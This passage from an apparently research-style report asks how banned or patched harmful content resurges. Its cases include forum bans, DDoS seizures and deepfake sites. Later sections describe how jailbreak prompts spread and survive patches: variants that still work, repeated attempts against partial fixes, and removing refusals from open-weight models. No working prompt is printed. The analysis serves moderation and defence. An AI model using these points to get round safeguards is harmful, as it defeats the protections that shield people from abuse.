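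The 1918 influenza pandemic is an example of interrupted spread. CIDRAP's *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007) reports that US cities that closed schools, churches and theatres early had peak weekly death rates about half those of cities that acted late or not at all. But cities that had held down the first wave were at greater risk of a larger second one when they lifted the restrictions. Total deaths fell by only 10% to 30% in the most successful cities, because many residents were still vulnerable. *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes* also reports that stronger first waves tended to be followed by weaker second ones, partly because they left fewer people to infect.

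The parallel is imperfect because cities reopened while the virus was still circulating, whereas a platform's ban on a deepfake stays in force. The deepfake returns only if someone has saved a copy and the platform fails to catch the new upload. If moderators delete the new copy as quickly as they deleted the first, they interrupt the second burst too.

Even with a known audience, small chance differences can determine whether there is a second wave. Wessel, Hua and colleagues (2011), in *Public health interventions for epidemics*, simulated influenza in a population of 10,000 with limited supplies of treatment. In one scenario, raising the number of people infected at the start from 6 to 12 reduced the number of waves from three to one. Rizoiu and colleagues found something similar in a model of retweets, where a cascade tends either to die almost at once or to grow large, and nobody can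 tell at the start which it will do. A takedown in the first hour may therefore stop a picture that would have reached thousands of people or one that was about to disappear anyway, and the record of the first burst could look the same in both cases.

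## What happens when a community or service is shut down

Closing a forum or website makes thousands of items unavailable on the same day. It also separates the people who might upload them again from one another and from their usual audience, whereas deleting individual posts leaves them in touch.

For jailbreak prompts, the nearest example is Reddit's ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had more than 229,000 members. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported the ban on 18 December 2025, the day it took effect. In its notice, Reddit cited only a breach of Rule 8, which usually covers interference with normal use of the site. Members reportedly had no warning. Many were joining Discord servers, and some were moving their prompts to decentralized platforms.

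That report came out within hours of the ban, too early to show how many people moved or whether they stayed. Reddit doesn't seem to have explained the decision further, and nobody seems to have published a count of jailbreak posts before and after the ban. The membership figure is no substitute for that count, because it may include many people who joined and never came back.

Even a good count would be hard to interpret, because other platforms acted at about the same time. X had announced terms, effective 15 January 2026, that forbid jailbreaking, and PiunikaWeb also reported that GitHub was removing repositories. If a prompt disappeared that winter, any of the three companies might have been responsible. The best measurements come from other kinds of communities and services that were shut down.

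### Two forums that moved to their own websites

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two Reddit communities that set up their own websites: r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017. It stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020 and banned the community four months later.

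The researchers compared the last 120 days of posting on Reddit with the first 120 days on the new websites. They fitted one straight line to the daily counts before the move and another to the counts after it, leaving out 15 days on each side of the move. They estimated the immediate loss as the gap between the two lines on the day of the move.

| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate loss of daily active users | 4,774 (65%) | 777 (116%) |
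| Immediate loss of daily posts | 14,416 (55%) | 2,651 (73%) |
| Immediate loss of daily newcomers | 78 (30%) | 215 (150%) |
| People who posted, 120 days before | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| People who posted, 120 days after | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Total posts, 120 days before | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
| Total posts, 120 days after | 2.67 million | 411,000 |

The percentages compare each loss with the average daily level before the move. Two exceed 100% because r/Incels had been growing, so its activity by the day of the ban was well above that average.

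Horta Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the bans substantially reduced activity, but the totals in the lower half of the table complicate that conclusion. The new sites had 52% and 87% fewer people posting, yet the number of posts over the whole period fell by only 10% in one case and rose by 15% in the other. These totals include some days that the researchers left out of their lines, such as those with a lot of apparent spam. But activity can drop steeply at first and still reach a similar total if it then recovers.

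On the new site for Trump supporters, news seems to have driven the recovery. The numbers of posts and users rose sharply around the killing of George Floyd on 25 May 2020 and the protests that followed. When the researchers left out everything after 24 May, the upward trend disappeared.

Far fewer people can therefore pass on an item reposted to such a site, but nearly as many posts may still appear there because the remaining members each write more. To find out whether these members had changed their habits, the researchers looked for identical usernames before and after the move, and matched 8,651 people from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels.

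The users who moved had been unusually active on Reddit, averaging 127 posts each on r/The_Donald and 320 on r/Incels, compared with 37 and 20 for all users who posted. After the move they typically posted less, at about 57% and 69% of their earlier rates. The new sites were still busy for their size because the members who moved were the committed ones.

The most active 25% of the matched users posted about a quarter as much as before, while the least active 25% at least doubled their posting. Part of that pattern would appear even if nobody's habits had changed, because people who are unusually active in one period tend to be less active in the next, and someone who posted only once on Reddit had to post at least once on the new site to be matched.

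Of the two forums, r/The_Donald had longer to prepare. Reddit *quarantined* it, hiding it from search results and the front page, about eight months before stopping most members from posting. The moderators used that time to build a backup site and promote it in pinned posts. Reddit quarantined r/Incels only two weeks before banning it, although a core member had already discussed leaving Reddit. The number of people posting fell by about half for r/The_Donald and by seven-eighths for r/Incels.

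Two forums are too few to show that the warning made the difference. If it did, r/ChatGPTJailbreak probably lost a large part of its audience. A ban also makes a forum's earlier posts inaccessible, including any that might have directed members to a new address.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose forums whose leaders had organized a move to a public website, so their results describe what happens when a community comes back but can't show how often banned communities come back.

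### People who stayed on Reddit

Most members of a banned community can stay on the platform. After Reddit banned five communities for harassment in 2015, several research groups studied what their members did next. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues summarize those studies as showing that members who stayed used much less hate speech and that Reddit quickly dealt with attempts to set up replacement communities. Newell and colleagues found that the sites people moved to struggled to offer the same variety of communities as Reddit.

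One of those sites was Voat, which resembled Reddit but had looser rules. When Reddit banned a large QAnon conspiracy forum in September 2018, Voat had its most new registrations in a day since 2015, according to *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025). But Reddit had 158 times as much activity as Voat across six general-interest communities, such as those for jokes and pictures. The gap may have been narrower for the banned topics, which were a main reason to use Voat.

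Reddit carried out a much larger set of bans in 2020. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, analysed 53 million comments by nearly 34,000 users. They found that 15.6% of the affected users left Reddit and the rest became 4.1% less toxic on average. A small group became markedly more toxic but had little overall effect on the platform.

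*The Great Ban* (2024), an earlier study of the same bans, found that the people who left Reddit had the highest median toxicity. They may also have been the most likely to keep sharing the banned material elsewhere, but a study confined to Reddit can't track them. Toxicity is a measure of how people write, so someone who reposts jailbreak prompts in polite language could score low.

### Groups that merge and break up

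Some platforms close groups one at a time as they find them, so new groups form while others disappear. In *New Online Ecology of Adversarial Aggregates*, Johnson, Zheng and colleagues (2016) tracked this process among supporters of the Islamic State (ISIS) on VKontakte, a Russian social network. They chose VKontakte because Facebook shut down such groups almost immediately. Between January and August 2015, they found 196 groups with 108,086 individual followers.

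A typical group grew over time and then abruptly lost all its followers when somebody shut it down. On a graph, its size looked like a shark's fin. The groups also adapted:

- 15% changed their names.
- 7% switched between being open to everyone and being visible only to followers.
- 4% disappeared completely and later came back under another identity with most of the same followers, typically more than 60%.

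The last figure is a share of all 196 groups, or about eight of them, so the rate of return among groups that were shut down may have been higher. Johnson and colleagues found no shutdowns and no such adaptations among civil protest groups, which suggests that the ISIS groups adapted in response to pressure.

Groups that came back survived about 0.9 times as long as groups that made no adaptations. The researchers attribute this to unusually heavy attacks on the groups that returned, which they say would otherwise have lasted a much shorter time. A group also risks losing followers while it is gone, because they don't know when it will reappear or under what name.

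To explain the shark fins, Johnson and colleagues built a model with only two processes. Individuals and groups join together (merging), and now and then somebody shuts down a group and scatters its followers (breaking). Larger groups attract more members and more attention from moderators, so both processes speed up with size. Their equations imply that a group with s followers has these rates:

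rate of merging = 2 × ν_coal × s / N

rate of shutdown = ν_frag × s / N

Here N is the number of follows that all the potential supporters could make. The constants ν_coal and ν_frag set how common merging and shutdowns are overall. A group of 1,000 experiences both events ten times as fast as a group of 100. The chance that its next event is a shutdown is the same for both groups, because s and N cancel out:

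ν_frag / (ν_frag + 2 × ν_coal)

In this model, a group's popularity affects how soon moderators close it, but not whether they do so before its next merger or whether its followers stay interested afterwards. After every closure, the followers return to the pool as separate individuals and join other groups within weeks. The model doesn't include followers coming back together, as the 4% did.

In the model, large groups form partly by absorbing small ones, so breaking up small groups early deprives the large ones of members. When the researchers added a cost for each shutdown, this worked better than targeting the largest groups. They showed this only in theory, and small groups are harder to find, as the model assumes. For jailbreak prompts, this strategy would mean searching for small Discord servers, many of them private, before their members gathered in a forum as large as r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

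An item's own appeal still matters in this model. Suppose each follower has a probability p of passing an item to another and a probability q of losing interest, over the same short period. The item can't spread through the whole network as long as

ν_frag > ν_coal × p / q

If p is 10% and q is 20%, shutdowns must be at least half as common as mergers. Containing an item that people share twice as readily requires twice the rate of shutdowns. If an early burst shows how readily people share an item, it might therefore help predict whether scattering a community will contain the item.

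### Attack services that reopened within days

The most precise figures on closures and returns come from another kind of online crime, DDoS-for-hire services, which customers pay to flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) stud two waves of seizures in which police took control of the services' web addresses. Several of the researchers had worked with the police on the operation and hosted the notices shown at the seized addresses, so they could count visits directly.

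| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11, nine of them for the second time |
| Services that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Visits to the reopened sites | 80% to 90% below the earlier level | Very few, falling to almost none |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20% to 40%, for about six weeks at most | No clear effect |

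Services reopened much more easily than they regained an audience. Most visitors didn't come back, even though most of the services that returned after the first wave used addresses that closely resembled the old ones, and operators announced the new addresses on Telegram. Some also offered extra days of service to make up for the interruption.

The number of attacks recovered anyway. The two largest services, which by their own counts carried out more than half of all attacks, survived both waves. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery to smaller services that set up afterwards, none of which gained a large share of the market. Attacks often decline around Christmas, so part of the fall may have been seasonal, and the seizures may have had even less effect.

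Police could seize a service a second time only if it had returned, so all nine services that they seized twice had already come back once. All nine came back again after the second seizure, but so did the two services seized for the first time in May. Because every service in both groups returned, these cases don't show whether a past return predicts a future one.

Some operators prepared for closure in ways an observer could have noticed. In December 2018, US authorities seized 15 such services. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that one was back among the million most visited websites three days later. Its new address had existed since June but was unused until the seizure. Anyone who had found that address in the registration records beforehand would have had good reason to expect the service to return.

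Gyawali, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Binge, Bot, Repeat*, found 232 film piracy channels on Telegram that promoted a backup channel, often urging subscribers to join it in case Telegram removed the main one. Several channels could also share one automated account that delivered files, so a replacement channel only had to link to it. The researchers didn't measure how quickly removed channels returned, but a channel that has already moved some of its subscribers to a backup should lose fewer of them if Telegram removes it.

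A familiar name is a weaker sign that the same people are back. Anyone can reuse the name of a defunct service, so a buyer offered the criminal chatbot WormGPT can't tell from the name who is selling it. Vu and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for new addresses in the Telegram channels the services already ran.

### Deepfake sites before and after MrDeepfakes

After Reddit banned the forum r/deepfakes in February 2018, many members moved to MrDeepfakes, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). The new site lasted seven years; Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that it opened a week after the ban.

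The researchers studied activity on 4chan and two pornographic sites, which they call A and B, after MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May 2025. For each section devoted to sexual deepfakes, they built a *synthetic control*, a mix of the site's other pornographic sections weighted to match that section's trend in earlier months. The estimated effect of the closure is the difference between activity in the deepfake section and in this mix. The control accounts for any growth in pornographic posting across the whole site, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison.

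| Section | Average weekly gap over the 23 weeks after the intervention |
|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors |
| Site B, AI-generated images | 103 more posts and 11 more newly active contributors |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more posts |

Two other sections of site B, for fakes and for celebrities, showed no significant change. The large 4chan result is also less certain than it appears. The researchers repeated the analysis on other boards as if each had been the affected one. The requests board stood out most among the ten, but that would happen by chance one time in ten. 4chan had also been offline for 11 days in April.

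Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro can't separate the effect of the closure from that of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the House had passed a week earlier. On site A, activity began to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepfakes closed, so the closure can't have started the rise, although it may have added to it. Users may have been anticipating the law or responding to a British online safety deadline on 16 March.

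Much of the growth does not appear to have been migration. Site A's extra 111 newly active contributors a week add up to about 2,560 over 23 weeks, but an earlier count found only 1,880 people who had ever posted media on MrDeepfakes. The larger figure may include some people more than once, since anyone who hadn't posted for two months counted as newly active. Even so, displaced contributors probably can't account for the whole increase on site A, let alone on all three sites.

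Most of the activity on 4chan concerned new images. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts on the requests board and classed 86.1% as requests for fakes. Posters often described the people depicted as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates, and most seemed to be private individuals. More abuse can therefore follow a closure even if none of the closed site's images reappear.

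### Following suppliers instead of items

These cases suggest that after a closure, moderators might do better to watch the people who supplied the material than to rank items by their early bursts of sharing. The members who followed the two Reddit forums to new websites had been among the heaviest posters, and some operators of attack services had new addresses ready before police acted. The 28 persistent jailbreak prompt writers identified by Shen and colleagues would be natural candidates for this kind of monitoring.

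Suppliers matter partly because everything in a forum goes offline together. Suppose a platform closes two forums with 500 prompts each. The organizers of the first open a new site and repost 100 of its prompts, while the organizers of the second give up and none of its prompts return. Across both forums, 10% have come back. Someone who knew which organizers would continue could have forecast 20% for the first forum and zero for the second, without looking at any prompt's history.

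That person would still have to guess which 100 of the 500 prompts the organizers would repost. Early bursts of sharing might help with that guess, since organizers would probably start with prompts that had been popular. The supplier's persistence and the item's popularity could therefore predict reposting better together than either does alone.

The recovery of DDoS attacks is the best evidence against tracking only the suppliers that were shut down. Attacks returned to their previous level because customers could go elsewhere. The seized services lost most of their customers, so someone watching only those services might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. In the deepfake case, too, the sections that grew in 2025 belonged to sites that were already running.

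How much this weakens the case depends on what is expected to return. Attack services are much alike, so a new supplier can fully replace an old one. But a fake picture of a particular councillor may never reappear, even if a new website fills up with pictures of other people. Jailbreak prompts fall somewhere in between, because users mostly want a prompt that works, and a new author can write one without reviving the old text.

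Nobody has compared the two approaches. The studies of closures counted posts, users, visits or attacks, but didn't record early bursts of sharing for individual items. A list of known suppliers would miss some of the people whose reposts matter most to victims. The person who uploads the councillor's picture again may be a neighbour who saved it months ago, has never posted on a deepfake forum and has no followers.

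## What patching a model does to a circulating prompt

A jailbreak prompt that someone has saved for years may no longer work, because the developer may have patched the model. After a patch, every copy of the prompt is still online, but all of them stop working on that model at the same time. The fake picture of the councillor, by contrast, will still do harm if a neighbour who kept it posts it years later.

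After a developer patches a model against a jailbreak prompt, people can still copy the prompt from old posts, but it no longer works, like a discount code that a shop has cancelled. Platforms have no equivalent way to disable a meme. They can delete copies of a joke or show it to fewer people, but they can't make everyone stop finding it funny overnight.

Patches are often incomplete. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a patch may lower a prompt's success rate without taking it to zero. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested worked on fewer than one in ten forbidden requests. The rest worked on at least one in ten, and altered versions of the strongest prompts regained much of their effect. These results are three years old, and the best safeguards have since become much stronger.

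### Retraining, filters and bans

A developer can retrain the model to refuse more often. The developer can also update a separate filter, usually called a classifier, which checks requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. Banning an account isn't a patch, because the prompt still works for everyone else and the banned user can still post it on a forum.

| Measure | Effect on a circulating prompt | Who is affected | Typical speed |
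|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | The model refuses more often | Everyone who uses the new version | Often months |
| Updating a filter | The filter blocks the request or the answer | Everyone whose messages pass through it | Days to weeks |
| Banning accounts | None | Only the banned users | As soon as the developer identifies them |

Filters are quicker to change than models because they are smaller. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a leading model is so slow and expensive that its safety training often lags behind the latest jailbreaks by months. When a report described a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic (2026) trained an improved filter to block the behaviour.

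Patching could in principle be faster still. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a hypothetical developer that patches newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours might argue that its safeguards are adequate. Someone who found a working prompt would get only a few harmful answers before it failed. At that speed, most people who saw the prompt on a forum would be too late to use it, if the developer had noticed it.

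Some safeguards now depend on the user as well. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company can make the model refuse more readily for people it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Two people could therefore try the same prompt on the same day and get different results. Researchers who use forum comments to date a patch would have to allow for this.

They would also have to decide what "works" means. Within days of Fable 5's launch in June 2026, an AI researcher claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the demonstration had overcome only the model's conversational refusals. Separate filters enforce the model's strongest protections, and they keep running when a prompt gets past the refusals. So a prompt can draw enthusiastic comments for producing rude or mildly forbidden text even if it is useless for anything dangerous.

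### Filters that fall behind

A filter that nobody updates gradually gets worse because people start using different prompts. Piet and colleagues measured this with their 2023 data, much of which they simulated from votes on a prompt website. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

The detector retrained weekly missed about 0.3% of jailbreaks on average, compared with about 4% for the unchanged detector. The researchers set both detectors to wrongly flag one harmless message in a thousand. Out of 10,000 attempted jailbreaks, the retrained detector would miss about 30 and the unchanged one about 400.

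Each week, the current detector labeled the new messages as jailbreaks or harmless requests, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels, so nobody had to label the messages by hand. This worked because most prompts changed slowly. When the researchers tried two kinds of automated attack that were not in the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers. A slower method, which tests whether a suspicious prompt also gets the model to answer other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%.

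The miss rate rose because the detector increasingly missed newer material, not because old prompts were starting to work again. The old prompts were still in its training data. Weekly retraining also kept the data from earlier weeks, so if a prompt came back unaltered, the filter would already have been trained on that exact text. If a family of prompts becomes useful again on a model with a well-maintained filter, the working version will probably be new.

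### Old jailbreaks on recent models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards by trying to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness that produced forbidden answers about biological misuse. On the second, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours.

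However, AISI found much less progress on subjects other than biological misuse, which is one of the most heavily defended. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, and how much effort a company had put into its defences seemed to matter more. A prompt from 2024 that fails on one company's newest model may therefore still work on another's.

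At the time, AISI had found a *universal jailbreak* for every system it had tested, meaning one that works across many kinds of forbidden request. According to Anthropic, testers including AISI had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 by June 2026 without finding one.

OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%.

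A company's choice of test prompts can exaggerate such gains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of prompts that other AI models wrote to defeat past GPT models. The older models were bound to do badly on it, and a new model might well do better even if its safeguards were no stronger overall. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognize one attacker's style, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in training. All the tests ran without the filters that protect the public version. Because AI models wrote the prompts, the results are only indirect evidence about the ones people share on Reddit or Discord.

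A company called 0DIN, which collects jailbreaks from security researchers, has come closer to following the same prompts from one release to the next. 0DIN counted how many jailbreaks in its catalogue worked on three Anthropic models:

| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working jailbreaks | 130 | 91 | 11, in an unfinished test |

If the 91 were all among the 130, then 70% of the working jailbreaks survived the first of these releases. At most 12% of the 91 survived the second, though that figure would probably have been higher if 0DIN had been able to finish its tests. A new release can evidently leave most old jailbreaks working or disable nearly all of them.

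*JailMeter* (2026) found a similar decline when it retried 11 published methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models. The methods were generally less successful on newer models. But smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions and gave answers that were useless to an attacker. A prompt that failed this way could therefore work on a more capable model, unless the developer had also improved its refusals.

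### The ChatGPT image prompt of 2026

A 2026 case shows how a patch can stop one version of a prompt without ending the problem. In May, the British security company Mindgard told OpenAI that ChatGPT could be led to produce sexual and violent images, according to the security software company Malwarebytes. The BBC covered the findings in June. OpenAI said it had investigated "this trend" and added safeguards against that type of prompt, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026). Mindgard's researchers said variations still worked, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026).

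The prompt was adapted from one that people already used widely for humour. A researcher who counted only posts of the harmful version would have missed most of the people who had something close to it. Sharing of the harmless original might have been the more useful warning sign, although many joke prompts become popular and are never adapted into anything harmful.

OpenAI's patch also did not protect other companies' models. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the jailbreak worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. Mindgard's founder said people could adapt the technique to make deepfakes of real individuals. Axios tried the prompt and met repeated refusals, but Mindgard said the prompt could still succeed over many attempts.

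Both accounts can be true. Suppose a prompt works 10% of the time and each attempt is independent. Someone who tried it three times would have a 73% chance of seeing only refusals (0.9³), while someone who tried it 20 times would have an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). A few failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that a patch has worked, and persistent users may keep recommending a prompt that casual users have given up on.

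The weakness may also outlast the model. OpenAI released a new image model in September, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) says the model's core safeguards have the same foundations as the previous model's, with some additions. In October, researchers reported a way to get nude images from recent OpenAI and Google models, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026). Their method may be unrelated to the June prompt, so the report isn't evidence that the prompt came back.

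### How a loss of function could slow sharing

The branching number n*, the average number of further posts that one post directly causes, can be used to show how a patch might affect sharing. The figures here are invented. Assume that people share a prompt in proportion to how often it works, and that n* is 0.8 when the success rate is 95%. Then:

n* = 0.8 × (success rate / 95%)

expected posts, including the first = 1 / (1 − n*)

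| Situation | Success rate | n* | Expected posts from one post | Fresh starts needed for 50 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 95% | 0.80 | 5.0 | 10 |
| After the patch | 10% | 0.08 | 1.1 | 46 |
| A partly successful variant | 50% | 0.42 | 1.7 | 29 |

In this example, the patch nearly stops the prompt from spreading, even though no copies have been deleted. The last column gives the number of people who would have to post the prompt independently, rather than in response to an earlier post, for it to reach 50 posts in all. After the patch, almost all of the posts have to be independent. The variant succeeds more than half as often as the original, but each post of it leads to only 0.7 further posts, compared with 4 for the original.

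Real sharing wouldn't depend so closely on whether a prompt works, since some people pass on prompts that no longer do. If a quarter of the original sharing didn't depend on success, n* after the patch would be about 0.26 instead of 0.08, and one post would lead to about 1.4 posts in all, still far below 5.

A patch would also distort measurements of the first burst, though probably differently from a takedown. Deleting every copy stops sharing at once, but after a patch people can keep sharing the prompt until they learn it no longer works, so sharing should decline more gradually. That decline could look just like ordinary loss of interest, and a classifier trained on memes would be unable to distinguish the two.

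Popular prompts may also stop working sooner. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks gives those already public the highest score for how easily an attacker could obtain them. If developers patch the most severe jailbreaks first, wide early sharing would make a patch more likely. It would also leave more people with a copy they could try to adapt. These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is stronger.

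### What could restart sharing

A patched prompt becomes worth sharing again if someone finds a variant that works, a filter becomes weaker, or the prompt works on a new or downloadable model.

**Variants** are the hardest of these to predict because they can appear at any time. A text-matching program would also record a completely rewritten prompt as new, even if the underlying idea were the same.

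**New models** could accidentally make old jailbreak prompts work again. Language models first go through *pretraining* on a huge body of text, then *post-training*, which includes teaching them to refuse harmful requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how much each stage affects which jailbreaks work. They started with small models from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, then used the same safety training to make two versions of each model, for a total of 150.

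In 67% of model pairs that shared a pretraining run, the same one of 91 jailbreak templates worked best on both models. The share was 27% for pairs with separate pretraining runs on the same data, and it would be about 1% by chance. Repeating pretraining can therefore change which prompt works best, even if the developer uses the same data and safety training.

The most effective 10% of prompts on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another pretraining run. A new model might therefore change the ranking of the old prompts more than the overall danger. That would weaken the hypothesis, because the prompt that surged after a release might be one that had attracted little interest before.

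Commercial models are far larger than these, many have protective filters, and their developers deliberately train them against known jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues, by contrast, removed test prompts that also appeared in the safety training. OpenAI says it tests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, which should catch many accidental revivals before release.

**Weaker filters** are another possibility. Developers also adjust filters to block fewer harmless requests, and a loosened filter could let through an old prompt that the stricter version had stopped. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology filter and retraining it to block fewer harmless requests, then checked that it would still generally block harmful ones. The cybersecurity filters for Fable 5.1 also cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, and Anthropic found no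 evidence of a critical jailbreak for the newer model. It is unknown whether loosening a filter has ever caused a new burst of sharing.

**Open-weight models** can be downloaded, and their developers can't patch the copies people have saved. AISI's July 2026 comparison found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A criminal who lost access to a capable closed model through a patch might therefore find similar abilities in an open one within about half a year. A study that followed patched prompts for only a month or two would miss any return this caused.

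Open-weight models could also make jailbreak prompts less necessary. According to AISI's December 2025 report, basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's refusals. People who can do that, or download a version somebody else has altered, no longer need a jailbreak prompt. Some crime-forum users turned to well-established prompts for downloadable models, which suggests that some demand remains, but it may not last.

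Prompts can also lose their value without a patch. An old prompt may still work on an old model but interest no one, because other tools can now do the same thing. Anthropic's draft scale gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw at the time, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today it would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

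### Release dates as an alternative predictor

Most of these events have dates and come from outside the forum where people share the prompt. This supports the earlier suggestion that release dates may be better than first bursts at predicting when patched prompts resurge, though it remains a hypothesis. Release dates would not need to predict very well to do better, since even for ordinary memes on Facebook, features of the first burst were barely better than guessing at predicting whether a second would come early or late.

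The evidence in favour is anecdotal. The claims to have jailbroken Fable 5 appeared within days of its launch, and 0DIN found working jailbreaks in its own catalogue on the first day. But activity after a release may consist mainly of new prompts. AISI's experts had to develop a new jailbreak for the better defended of their two systems, and forum users may have to do the same. A count of all jailbreak posts would rise whether old prompts returned or users wrote new ones, so a proper test must count old and new families separately.

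A test of whether model releases trigger resurgences also needs to allow for how often companies release models. Suppose the main developers together release 24 models a year, evenly spaced, and a researcher counts any resurgence that begins within a week after a release as support for the hypothesis. Those weeks cover 168 days, or 46% of the year, so nearly half of all resurgences would count even if releases had no effect. If the researcher counted only the four releases a year from the company whose model the prompt targets, the weeks would cover 28 days, or about 8% of the year, and a high success rate would be much more convincing.

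A developer may not need a forecast, because it can run its whole collection of old prompts on a new model before release and see which ones work. Forum moderators usually learn of a release when everyone else does, but they could still search for old prompt families in the days that follow. Early bursts of sharing might help them choose which families to search for first, though Chang and colleagues' results suggest that last year's most popular family may not be the best place to start.

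## Re-uploads and newly generated harmful images and video

Hash matching is the closest platforms can get to patching a finished picture. It lets them block a known picture whenever someone tries to post it again. This works well against copies of one file, but anyone with an image generator can make a new picture of the same person that no stored hash will match.

### How hash matching works

Suppose a platform has removed the fake picture of the invented councillor and wants to keep it from coming back. It would take four steps:

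1. It computes a fingerprint, or hash, of the picture. This is a string of digits much shorter than the file.
2. It sets a distance threshold, which is the largest number of differing digits at which it will still treat two pictures as the same.
3. It adds the fingerprint to a list and may share the list with other platforms, which can then look for the picture without ever receiving it.
4. It computes the fingerprint of every new upload and compares it with the list. If the distance is within the threshold, it blocks the upload or sends it to a moderator.

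Some fingerprints change completely if a single digit of the file changes, so they find only exact copies. Others describe roughly what a picture looks like. A very simple one divides the picture into 16 squares and records a 1 for each square that is brighter than the picture's average and a 0 for each darker one. The fingerprints in this table are invented:

| Picture | Fingerprint | Digits that differ from the original |
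|---|---|---|
| Original fake | 1111 1001 1001 0000 | 0 |
| The fake, saved at lower quality | 1111 1001 1001 0000 | 0 |
| The fake, with two edges cropped off | 0111 0001 0001 0000 | 3 |
| A stranger's holiday portrait | 1111 1101 1101 0100 | 3 |

If the platform accepts only exact matches, it catches the lower-quality copy but misses the cropped one. Raising the threshold to 3 catches the cropped copy but also blocks the stranger's portrait.

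Loosening the threshold quickly increases the number of false matches. If these fingerprints were random, an unrelated picture would match the fake's fingerprint perfectly about once in 65,536 uploads, but would come within three digits about once in 94. A platform that receives a million pictures a day would get about 15 false matches if it required a perfect match, and more than 10,000 if it allowed three digits to differ. Real fingerprints are much longer, so chance matches are far rarer. But photographs aren't random. Many portraits show a dark figure against a bright background, for example, and so can have similar fingerprints. Each fingerprint on the list also adds another chance of a false match.

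### The Christchurch video

The best-measured case of re-uploading a video is the footage of the March 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the gunman streamed live on Facebook. According to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), the video had fewer than 200 views during the live stream and about 4,000 before Facebook removed it. Before Facebook knew about the video, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

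In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, blocking more than 1.2 million at upload and taking down about 300,000 after they had appeared. Matching therefore stopped about 80% of the copies Facebook found, and a smaller share of all copies if Facebook missed any.

Rosen, in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, blames the gaps on the number of versions of the video, more than 800 of which Facebook found to be visually distinct. A core group kept uploading edited versions to defeat the matching, while many other people changed the video unintentionally, for example by filming a television with a phone. Facebook added soundtrack matching, which could recognize some versions whose pictures had changed too much for visual matching.

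Matching that blocks 80% of re-uploads on average can still fail to contain a video, because it blocks nearly every copy of a version on the list but may miss every copy of one that isn't. Suppose each visible post leads to two attempts to upload the video again. If the platform blocked 80% of attempts at random, each visible post would lead to only 0.4 more, and the video would soon stop spreading. But a new version would keep spreading at the full rate until the platform added it to the list, so the speed of updating the list may matter more than the average.

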